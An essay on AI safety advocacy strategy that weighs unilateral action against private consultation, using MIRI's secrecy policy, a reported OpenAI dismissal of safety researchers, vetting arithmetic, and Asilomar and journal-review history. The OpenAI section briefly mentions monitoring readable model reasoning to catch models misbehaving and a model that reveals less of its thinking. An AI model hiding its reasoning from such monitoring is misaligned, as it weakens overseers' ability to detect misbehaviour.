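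*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the 2013 version of the article admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and that the 2016 version left this out. It lists other people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. People already face plenty of pressure not to act alone, including loyalty to friends and the threat of prison or lost funding. The essay concludes that critics of a plan should describe the specific harm they fear instead of appealing to a general rule.

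That is good advice, but the examples prove less than they seem to. Tubman and Schindler defied people with opposite aims, so the model doesn't apply to them. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, disagreed with colleagues who also wanted to save patients, but a hospital could have stopped the handwashing if it had failed. None of these cases involves someone making an irreversible mistake after equally well-informed allies advised against acting.

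One reader of the essay observed that agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it separately, so a community that discourages independent thinking makes its own consensus less reliable. If most members took their opinion from one admired figure, a large majority may reflect only that person's judgement. This supports deferring to the group on whether to act while continuing to disagree openly.

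The other noted that Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers exposed, so they may have stayed silent to protect themselves rather than because they thought a leak would harm the public. The case for raising the bar depends on treating other people's silence as evidence against acting, and that evidence is weak if they would have kept quiet anyway. Lab employees who say nothing may fear for their jobs or their shares in the company, or may never have considered speaking. Before September 2026 very few had resigned with a warning as blunt as Coxon's, but Hubinger publicly agreed with him within a day, so the earlier silence was poor evidence that employees thought such a warning would do harm. Still, others may have had a good reason to keep quiet that Coxon didn't know, and asking them was the surest way to find out.

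## Arguments for and against discussing plans in private first

Many people in AI safety recommend that anyone planning a large public step first ask colleagues privately why they have kept quiet. Others think this habit kept the field silent for years about a danger that everyone had a right to hear about. The two sides often have different practices in mind.

### Four practices that people confuse

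Suppose a small policy group is thinking of running television advertisements about the risk of extinction from AI. It could keep something private in at least four ways:

| Practice | What the group does | What the public eventually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for criticism in confidence | Shows the script to ten informed people, hears their objections, then decides for itself | The whole plan |
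| Keeping the plan secret for good | Never reveals who paid for the advertisements or what they were meant to achieve | Only the advertisements |
| Deferring to a group | Lets the ten people vote and obeys the result | The plan, if they approve it |
| Staying silent about its beliefs | Makes advertisements about fake videos instead, because extinction sounds too strange | A concern that isn't the group's main one |

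A person can favour some of these and reject others without contradicting themselves. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) that the institute would stop publishing most of its research. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people to say openly what they believe about AI. While preparing a book on the subject, he also privately asked a friend who knew Washington which endorsements would impress people there.

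### The case for a private conversation first

People criticise a plan more freely when their criticism won't appear in public. An adviser who calls an ally's campaign foolish on a podcast embarrasses the ally and gives opponents something to quote. Similarly, at MIRI's closed research retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, researchers said they could think more freely and that their brainstorming went further. But they were inventing ideas, which may require more privacy than judging a finished plan. Privacy also protects planners who ignore good advice, since nobody else knows they received it.

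Some plans contain information that could do harm if it spread. For example, a lab employee who wants to warn the public about a new model may be tempted to explain how it works. A few trusted readers can catch such details before publication. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote an internal policy on handling information that could speed up AI development, and asked outsiders such as Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky for comments before publishing it. These reviewers could criticise the rules without seeing the secrets the rules protect.

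Most campaign plans, such as the route of a march, contain no secrets that would help anyone build AI. Each extra adviser might also leak the plan, so a planner who worries about secrecy will consult fewer people, and probably those who already agree.

Discussing a plan in private first lets planners revise it before it makes a first impression on a mass audience, which is hard to undo. The objection is that audiences seldom change their minds after hearing something once. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If a good conversation changes so little, a clumsy one probably does little lasting damage. This reasoning doesn't apply to violence that makes the news for weeks, or to a bill that legislators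 have already voted down.

Allies who talk beforehand can also avoid working against each other. For example, a phone call could stop one group from attacking a legislator whom another has spent months persuading. But allies who try to agree on everything may end up saying very little. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA spent two weeks pushing to include specific risks, then declined to sign and submitted its own text.

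The drafters may have judged their readers correctly, and the essay calls their choice defensible. But they went well beyond what was needed to avoid a clash, since ten organisations could have told one another their plans and still sent ten different letters.

### What a small circle can miss

The value of private advice depends on who gives it, and people in AI safety tend to know the same people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own channels for sharing work outside peer-reviewed journals. These channels are fast, but strangers see less of the work. As the discussion of the unilateralist's curse showed, consulting more people helps much less when their opinions all rest on the same mistake.

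The head of CeSIA met this problem when choosing where to work. Senior people often said that an institution was "already covered", which sometimes turned out to mean that one person had given one talk there in 2023. A newcomer who took the advice would not have approached the institution. Such advice can do harm without anyone noticing, because nobody sees the meetings it prevented.

Many of the best-informed advisers have ties to the companies that a campaign would restrain. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. An adviser who owns shares in a lab may honestly believe that a protest outside it would be counterproductive, and the planner can't easily tell whether the shares influenced that belief. But lab employees know things that outsiders don't, such as which executives might respond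 to pressure. If these employees declare their interests, a planner can use their information without deferring to them on whether to act.

When a plan is discussed in private, the people it would affect usually have no say. Ten AI experts cannot speak for workers who might lose their jobs because development slowed down, or for families who might die because it didn't. Defenders of private discussion answer that the public will have its say once the plan is public. That is a good answer for a proposed law, which people can still oppose, but a poor one for an irreversible action.

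Waiting for advice also reduces a campaign's value, especially when time is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 70% chance of being good, with a value of 10, and a 30% chance of being harmful, with a value of −10. Launching it immediately has an expected value of 4. Advisers would stop half of the harmful campaigns but also one in ten of the good ones. Their advice raises the expected value to 4.8, but if the delay removes more than about 13% of a good campaign's value, the group does better to launch immediately.

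The case for seeking advice is stronger when the possible harm is greater. If the harmful version is worth −30, launching without advice has an expected value of −2, so the group shouldn't do it. With advice, the expected value is 1.8, and consulting is better than dropping the plan unless the delay removes about 29% of a good campaign's value. A short deadline is therefore a good reason to consult quickly, or to skip consulting for minor actions, but a weaker reason to skip it when a mistake would be disastrous.

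Private talks can also look like a conspiracy if someone else reveals them, as happened to Jacob Coxon. Naming the advisers publicly would prevent much of this, but some people will advise only if they aren't named, possibly including the lab employees whose knowledge would help most.

### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

MIRI went much further than asking for advice in confidence when it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in November 2018. Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Computer scientists normally post their papers online for anyone to read. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction to worries about openness that the outlet had seen.

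MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to direct a powerful AI, and Soares explained that nobody could predict where such work would lead. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more reliable but no faster. In that case MIRI should publish everything. Or it might resemble probability theory, which is not itself a method for recognising pictures of cats but was central to discovering methods that do. Publishing might then help somebody build dangerous AI years later.

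This uncertainty also affected how researchers thought. If they looked only for ideas that were certainly safe to share, they would avoid many that were only probably safe, which might include the best ones. Under the new policy, they could think of an idea and discuss it with colleagues before worrying about publication. Soares also thought few outsiders would miss the work, because most had found little use for what MIRI had already published.

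MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers, raising money, and getting scientific feedback from visitors and people elsewhere would all be harder. Permanent secrecy can also work against consultation, since outsiders can't criticise what they never see. MIRI still expected the policy to speed up its research overall.

It is hard to say whether it did. MIRI later turned away from research, but the work might have failed anyway because the problem was very hard and the labs moved quickly. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for at least the cost of the undisclosed projects, the hours spent on them and any effect they had produced. An employee replied that people overrate the role of secrecy, and that fear of speeding up AI wasn't why the institute published no complete list of its work and spending. Donors still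 had difficulty judging what seven years of research had achieved, much as MIRI had predicted.

Some people blame the institute's culture for a more personal harm. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* is an account by a former researcher who had long avoided discussing the job in public, largely out of fear. But this person worked there from 2015 to 2017, before the policy began, so the policy cannot have caused the fear. The account is better evidence that a close-knit group can discourage its members from criticising it, with or without formal secrecy.

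The policy suited research that might have been dangerous to publish. It offers little support for keeping a campaign secret, because a campaign works only if people hear about it.

### Speaking plainly about extinction

People who get used to being careful about sharing plans may become careful about stating their beliefs too. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was much more worried, and replied that AI might begin to improve itself within as little as three years and wipe everyone out. Because the guests had all misjudged what the official was ready to hear, more advice from one another would not have corrected them.

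Soares argues that people should politely name the danger that really worries them rather than a milder one, because politicians can often tell when someone is hiding the real reason for a proposal. He adds that politicians may oppose a proposal because of the stated reason, even though they would have shared the real concern. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that by his account would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction.

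One of the drafters thought the veto proved that advice wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares pointed out that Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance had attacked AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary new industry, so they evidently hadn't understood that it was meant to prevent extinction. He admits that he and the drafter each saw support for the view they already held.

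His better evidence concerns early readers of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. This evidence is more useful because Soares reports how many people he asked. However, most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment, and praising a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. Several members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public.

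One commenter on the essay agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their concerns, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener finds it strange. The commenter also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already responded well to him in the summer of 2023. Another commenter put the risk of catastrophe closer to 25% than 90% and feared that a badly designed halt could make matters worse, so simply saying that AI development must stop would misrepresent their more complicated opinion. Someone with that opinion can still follow much of Soares's advice by saying plainly that the risk is unacceptable and that they distrust the available ways of stopping it.

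The CeSIA essay applies a similar argument to the whole field. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. If so, failing to reach policymakers is a bigger risk for advocates than making their case poorly. The essay also counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and says that many think tanks discuss extinction freely in private but obscure it in public. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its own website, which its head now considers a mistake.

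The estimate about policymakers is a guess based on the author's own meetings, and the author acknowledges an interest in it because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy. It has some independent support: of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and only 12 with civil society. CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words misses people who describe the same danger differently. A broader count found concerns about losing control of AI in about 7% of submissions, which is still a small share for a consultation about governing AI.

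The essay probably understates how many American legislators have now heard the argument, because it appeared before September 2026, when some members of Congress began to ask for advice themselves. It also doesn't fully answer the worry that advocacy could backfire. It says that AI policy is already partisan and the rules already flawed, but both could still get worse. Its case against self-censorship is stronger than its case against private discussion, since most of the conversations it recommends would be held privately in ministers' offices.

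### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Another problem is that a lab may regard an employee's request for outside advice as a leak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot read. Staff use this reasoning to catch models misbehaving.

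Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reconstructs what happened. After a news site reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, OpenAI began to look for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another safety organisation whom METR had hired for its investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

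The two sides give different reasons:

| | What the researcher says | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | Signal, the messaging app he used, was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups; he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets | All three broke clear rules on sensitive information |
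| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI said in a statement that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns (reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific examples. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* points out that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private even when its decision was justified. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI's decision was justified,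 and although the researchers' account is more detailed, they chose what to include.

Disappearing messages made the dispute harder to settle, and may have deleted the evidence that would have cleared the researchers. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation from thieves and hackers. Someone who consults outsiders on a sensitive matter is safer with written permission and a record that the employer can inspect, although an adviser may then speak less frankly.

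In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. Employees still withhold a good deal under a rule like this, but they know beforehand which subjects are off limits.

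OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company can often choose which employees the assessors speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but adds that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If he is right, lab employees will find it hard to follow advice to consult privately, because the company they are worried about can decide whom they may ask.

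### When each argument is strongest

Private discussion is most valuable before an irreversible action, especially if other people could have taken the same step and may know a reason not to. A lab employee considering publishing internal documents should almost always talk to somebody first, even if only a lawyer. The case for consulting others is also stronger if the advisers have different employers and donors and can answer within days, and weaker if they expect to have a veto.

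The case against private discussion is strongest when someone else has set a close deadline and a mistake would do little damage. A volunteer who wants to write to a legislator before a vote next week needs at most a friend to check the letter. The case is also strong when every available adviser works for the company the plan would restrain, or when the field has grown so cautious that most advisers will recommend waiting whatever the plan is.

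The arguments for confidential advice don't justify hiding one's beliefs about AI. Someone can keep the date of a campaign secret for a month and still tell any official who asks that AI might kill everyone. However, even the head of CeSIA accepts that holding back can make sense in a first meeting, when the official might agree to something useful without accepting the risk of catastrophe. This reason weakens with each later meeting, because the official may eventually ask why nobody mentioned the main danger.

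## How to have a high-stakes plan reviewed before acting

80,000 Hours advises people in fragile fields to consult other informed people about a plan that could damage everyone's work and, if possible, try to agree with them on its value. It recommends dropping the plan if a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm.

This gives critics power without giving any one of them a veto. But the size of a significant minority is undefined, so a planner with five advisers has to decide whether one firm objection is enough. That depends partly on what the adviser objects to and partly on whether the opinion is the adviser's own.

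### Harmful plans, useless plans and borrowed opinions

80,000 Hours advises planners not to worry much when others find a project unexciting, since somebody always will, but to be far more cautious when a trustworthy person is convinced that it would be very harmful. Suppose a group wants to run television advertisements about the risk of extinction from AI. If an adviser says that nobody will watch them, the group is mainly risking its own money and can reasonably go ahead. It should be more cautious if the adviser says that the advertisements will frighten off the only senator willing to sponsor a bill, because it would then be risking other people's work too.

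A useless project can still do harm if it keeps a better one from starting. 80,000 Hours gives itself as an example, saying that others in effective altruism held off from similar projects once it announced that it would research how to do good with a career. A planner should therefore ask advisers who else might do the same work, and whether they would do it better.

80,000 Hours also distinguishes a person's impression, which is what seems right to them, from their all-considered view, which takes other people's views into account. It recommends acting on the all-considered view when the stakes are high. But people should keep forming their own impressions, because otherwise they add nothing to what the group knows.

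For the same reason, a planner should ask reviewers for their own impressions, not for opinions borrowed from a respected colleague.

Even careful planners need outside opinions, because the plan that looks best to them is usually overrated. Suppose a group estimates the value of ten equally good plans, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the group chooses the plan with the highest estimate, it will overrate that plan by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

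### Which plans need a review, and whom to ask

Most plans don't need a formal review. 80,000 Hours says someone running a few events at a university needs little vetting, while someone campaigning for a major change in government policy needs a lot. A review is most useful when a mistake would hurt other people's work and be hard to undo.

80,000 Hours made a mistake of this kind in its early days. It won easy publicity by promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, for example in finance, to donate much of the salary. It wasn't confident this was the best option, and it later said several times that most people should do something else. Many people still think earning to give is the organisation's main recommendation.

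The reviewers should include somebody who knows the audience and somebody who knows the field well enough to explain why nobody is already carrying out the plan. The plan may fill a gap, or an earlier attempt may have failed without newcomers hearing about it. 80,000 Hours gives more weight to a record of good judgement than to credentials, and notes that a large number of non-experts can easily be more accurate than a few experts. Reviewers with different employers and donors are less likely to share a blind spot.

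The planner should ask each reviewer separately and collect all the answers before anyone discusses them. In an experiment that Jan Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011, students in Zurich estimated facts about geography and crime. When they could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Reviewers of a campaign could easily do the same. Discussion is useful once they have answered, because one of them may know a fact that changes everyone's mind.

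### What to send reviewers and what to write down

Two speakers at EA Global London 2018, a conference for effective altruists, advised making it easy for others to criticize a plan, for instance by sending them a one-page summary. A campaign's summary could state what the group will do and when, who will see the campaign, what results the group hopes for, and what it already fears could go wrong. The summary should leave out technical details that could help someone build more capable AI.

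The question sent with the plan's summary matters as much as the summary. "What do you think?" tends to get polite answers, so it is better to ask reviewers how likely the plan is to do serious harm and how that harm would happen.

Reviewers can also imagine that a year has passed and the campaign has been a disaster, then write down what went wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this exercise a premortem. It lets people be pessimistic, which is hard when a friend is excited about a plan. There is some evidence that it helps them think of reasons. Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found in 1989 that people explained an event at greater length when they had to treat it as certain than when it was only possible. But longer explanations aren't necessarily right, and the experiments didn't test whether people made better decisions.

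The planner should then keep a short written record of the reasons for the plan, the people consulted, and each objection with its reply. It can omit the names of advisers who need to stay anonymous. The record makes inconvenient objections harder to forget and lets the planner check later which advisers were right.

One of the EA Global speakers admitted asking for a lot of feedback and then going ahead with the original plan. The other suggested taking a week or two to absorb criticism before moving on. Planners are less likely to disregard the feedback they asked for if they write down, before any of it arrives, how many objections would stop the plan.

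### How many objections should stop a plan

Suppose that five reviewers judge a plan independently and each has a 16% chance of getting it wrong. This is the error rate from the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, where a harmful plan is worth −1 and a good one +1. If two objections stop the plan, a harmful plan goes ahead only when at least four of the five wrongly approve it:

5 × 0.16⁴ × 0.84 + 0.16⁵ ≈ 0.3%

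A good plan goes ahead only if nobody objects or just one person does, so the rule blocks it

1 − 0.84⁵ − 5 × 0.16 × 0.84⁴ ≈ 18%

of the time. Other rules make a different trade:

| Objections that stop the plan | Harmful plan goes ahead | Good plan is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | under 0.1% | 58% |
| Two | 0.3% | 18% |
| Three | 3% | 3% |

Blocking a plan after two objections instead of three stops about 3 more of every hundred harmful plans, but also about 15 more of every hundred good ones. If harmful and good plans are equally common, the stricter rule is better only when a harmful plan does more than about five times as much damage as a good one does good. If only one plan in five is harmful, the damage has to be about twenty times as large. The stricter rule suits a plan that might wreck a treaty negotiation, but would be far too cautious for a podcast.

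These figures hold only if the reviewers judge independently. If all five are always right or wrong together, both error rates return to 16%. If they are right or wrong together in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, a harmful plan goes ahead about 8% of the time.

The calculation also shows why reviewers should object only to serious harm. Suppose they object only if they think the plan's value is below −1, rather than below zero. A good plan then draws the two objections that would block it just 0.5% of the time, and a plan worth −2 still goes ahead only 0.3% of the time. A plan worth zero usually goes ahead, which does little damage. The drawback is that a plan worth −1 now goes ahead 19% of the time.

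Real objections come with reasons, so the group should count them only as a last resort. If two reviewers fear that an advertisement will offend Republicans, the group can rewrite it and ask them again. Some disagreements will remain after everybody has seen the same facts. It is then fairer to have decided in advance how many objections are enough to stop the plan than to leave that number to somebody who already wants to go ahead.

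### When there is no time

80,000 Hours normally advises people to work in a field for one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, but it makes an exception for emergencies. When COVID-19 arrived, some people who could help had no time to train for a year first, and 80,000 Hours doesn't think everyone without expertise should have done nothing.

A planner on a tight deadline usually still has time to phone reviewers. If each reviewer misjudges about 16% of both harmful and good plans, having two independent reviewers who can each stop the plan reduces the chance that a harmful one goes ahead from 16% to about 2.5%. They would also block 29% of good plans, so a planner in a hurry might let a single objection delay or shrink the plan instead of ending it.

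Reviewers should also judge whether the deadline is justified. Bostrom and colleagues note that Joseph Rotblat later thought he had overestimated the German threat that made him speak. Frightened people tend to feel that there is no time, and nearly everyone in AI safety has a reason to be frightened.

An employee who learns that a lab will release a dangerous model tomorrow can reasonably alert a regulator tonight, but should still get advice before publishing the lab's documents.

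### Small trials and option value

A group that is unsure about a plan can often try part of it. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) explains why this is useful. The option value of a choice is the expected value of having it available. The paper defines the reversibility of a decision as 1 divided by the direct cost of going back, so a step with ten times the direct cost is a tenth as reversible.

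The main example is a movement that isn't tied to any political party. Staying neutral keeps both options open, because the movement could still ally itself with a party later, but after doing so it would struggle to look neutral again. An AI safety group deciding whether to endorse candidates has the same problem.

Option value is no reason to wait if the group will learn nothing in the meantime or if the opportunity will soon disappear. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* (2023) notes that people often argue for holding off on an irreversible action because it can always be taken later. That reasoning works for founding a political party, but not for opposing a bill that comes to a vote next week. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, since many bad impressions fade if nobody keeps reviving them.

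A trial lets a group learn without waiting passively. Take the earlier example of a campaign with a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −30, which isn't worth launching without advice. Suppose that it is a national campaign, and that a trial in one town would correctly show, four times out of five, whether the campaign helps or harms. If the group goes national only after a good result, the expected value is

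0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 3.8

minus the cost of the trial and the delay. Schubert and Garfinkel draw the general conclusion that a group should spend more on research and testing when a decision is harder to reverse.

A small trial of a political campaign provides little evidence about how opponents will respond to a national one. Running an advertisement in one town can show how voters react, but a super PAC won't bother to respond to it there. Only people who know the opponents can help predict the backlash to a national campaign.

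Rejecting an irreversible step once is also not enough. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that a movement which keeps getting the chance to take such a step will almost certainly do so eventually, unless the probability of taking it each time falls towards zero. A 2% chance each month becomes a 52% chance over three years. A group that rejects a plan should therefore write down why, so that its next director doesn't have to rediscover the reason.

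### The pause on recombinant DNA research

One person's objection started a much larger review among biologists in the 1970s. At the end of 1970, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began preparing to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 can cause tumours, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people, so he contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop.

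Mertz gave up the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other people for their views. That summer he and about 80 scientists in Sicily discussed the hazards over beer until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. He also talked to virologists at the National Institutes of Health and to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and in the winter he suspended the work.

Berg's decision restrained only his own laboratory. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, could easily be copied inside bacteria. Other scientists soon asked for the materials, and some wanted to do the tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Berg as saying he was "really shocked". In April 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg agreed to ask researchers everywhere to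 postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

The committee's letter also went through review. A memo of 6 May 1974, *Biohazard Letter*, suggested opening a draft with an explanation, because its introduction might convey anxiety or recrimination. It also suggested mentioning environmental risks and, for balance, one or two specific benefits of the technology. Changes like these were easy to make before publication and would have been impossible afterwards.

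The letter appeared that July, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the purpose was to review the science and discuss how to deal with the hazards. The participants partly lifted the ban and drew up safety guidelines for the rest. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists later followed much the same order with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, moving from informal talks among colleagues to a public letter and then a conference.

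The pause was a good choice under uncertainty because the scientists could end it at any time, whereas nobody could have recalled a dangerous bacterium once it escaped. Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic since, but that doesn't show that the pause worked, because the feared experiments may have been harmless.

The people who held back lost out, while Pollack, whose objection had led them to do so, lost nothing. Mertz had a method that might have made her the first person to clone a gene. John Morrow, another student of Berg's, chose a frog gene that seemed safer and cloned it with Cohen and Boyer in 1973 without telling Berg, who was upset when he found out. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's techniques in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976.

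Scientists also disagreed about whether caution was worthwhile. At a smaller meeting at Asilomar in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would slow the fight against cancer. Black said that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the number of lives saved. Later critics complained that the 1975 conference concentrated on technical risks, neglected ethical and social questions, and left out many people whom the technology might affect. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, also breached the guidelines in the race to clone the gene for insulin.

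### Security review at scientific journals

Journals review many more cases than a single conference can. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, a group of 32 editors, most of them at American journals, agreed on voluntary guidelines for papers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), a paper should be changed or not published if an editor concludes that the potential harm of publishing it outweighs the benefit.

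The statement left editors to work out how to weigh one against the other. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected to this within months in *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines* (Falkow, 2003). Other critics doubted that editors could even tell which papers were dangerous.

In practice, editors almost never found one. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected these figures:

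| Publisher | Papers submitted | Singled out for security concerns |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology, after adopting the guidelines | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 (biology) | 28, none of them rejected for this reason |

Many journals had no procedure. In a survey described in *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy.

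The best-known dispute began in 2011, over two papers on how a bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board wanted the journals to remove some details. A meeting at the World Health Organization then recommended full publication, once officials had worked out how to explain the research to the public. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, reviewers in this and several similar disputes eventually decided in favour of publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds that editors usually asked the authors for more detail about their safety precautions, so the reviews did change some papers.

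Dangerous papers may be that rare, or the reviewers may have missed them. Rappert notes that little information exists on what the reviews achieved, so we can't tell which from the low numbers. Timing is probably part of the explanation. By the time a paper reaches an editor, the scientists have finished the experiment and may have discussed it at conferences, so rejecting the paper protects less than stopping the experiment would have. A rival journal may also publish an important paper that an editor turns down.

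A campaign planner can avoid the first of these problems by consulting people before paying for the advertisements. A reviewer who sees the plan a day before launch is in much the same position as the editor.

### A researcher's meetings with congressional staff

A much smaller example comes from AI safety. In spring 2023, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who writes under the name Orpheus wanted to talk to US congressional staff about the risk of extinction from AI. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes what happened in the form of an interview.

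Orpheus first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff. Most thought the idea important and neglected but found it hard to judge. Several favoured it, especially if Orpheus used particular tactics, and one fairly prominent person explicitly opposed it. The Center for AI Safety then approved the trip.

Going ahead was reasonable under the rule that 80,000 Hours proposes, because one objection among 10 or more people is hardly a significant minority. The objection's weight still depends on the reasons for it, though, which Orpheus doesn't give. The trip would not have happened if any respected colleague could have vetoed it.

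Orpheus also kept the first step small. After practising in role-plays and less important meetings, Orpheus planned to hold a few meetings with congressional staff and continue only if they went reasonably well. Orpheus eventually held about 50 to 70 in May and June. The staff were more open-minded than Orpheus had expected, and a few introduced Orpheus to members of Congress. Perhaps four staffers cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a law.

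Orpheus recognised that this trial had a weakness, because congressional staff are too polite to tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time or made AI safety seem sillier. A planner who relies on staff reactions needs a tougher test, such as whether an office sends its draft bill for comments, as some did.

Rumours spread afterwards that Orpheus had acted in "a rather unilateralist way". In an early version of the interview, Orpheus rejected the charge but regretted not having circulated a document setting out the reasoning, the people consulted and the known risks. Orpheus had consulted people, but colleagues who hadn't taken part could not see that. In 2026, Jacob Coxon's critics learned about advice in that case and made the opposite accusation, that there had been too much consultation. A written record also protects planners against that charge.

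After the interview appeared, a reader who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 pointed out that it never mentioned congressional committees, where much of the negotiation over bills takes place. Orpheus agreed that committees were extremely important. A planner who had consulted a dozen AI experts could still have benefited from an adviser who knew Congress.

### Reviewers who have nothing to lose

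People may blame a reviewer who approves a campaign that goes badly, but nobody will ever know how much good a blocked campaign would have done. Saying no is therefore safer for the reviewer's reputation, and this can influence even reviewers who aren't selfish.

Small increases in reviewers' caution can block many more good plans. In the example with five reviewers, suppose fear of blame makes each of them object to a good plan 30% of the time instead of 16%. The rule of two objections then blocks 47% of good plans instead of 18%. A planner can counter this caution by asking every reviewer to describe what will probably happen if the group does nothing. Reviewers who object could also suggest a version of the plan they would accept, which takes more effort than refusing.

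80,000 Hours warns that people become less willing to criticise somebody as that person becomes more successful, just when their mistakes start to matter more. A board that can overrule its director helps, as does a reviewer who doesn't depend on the planner for money.

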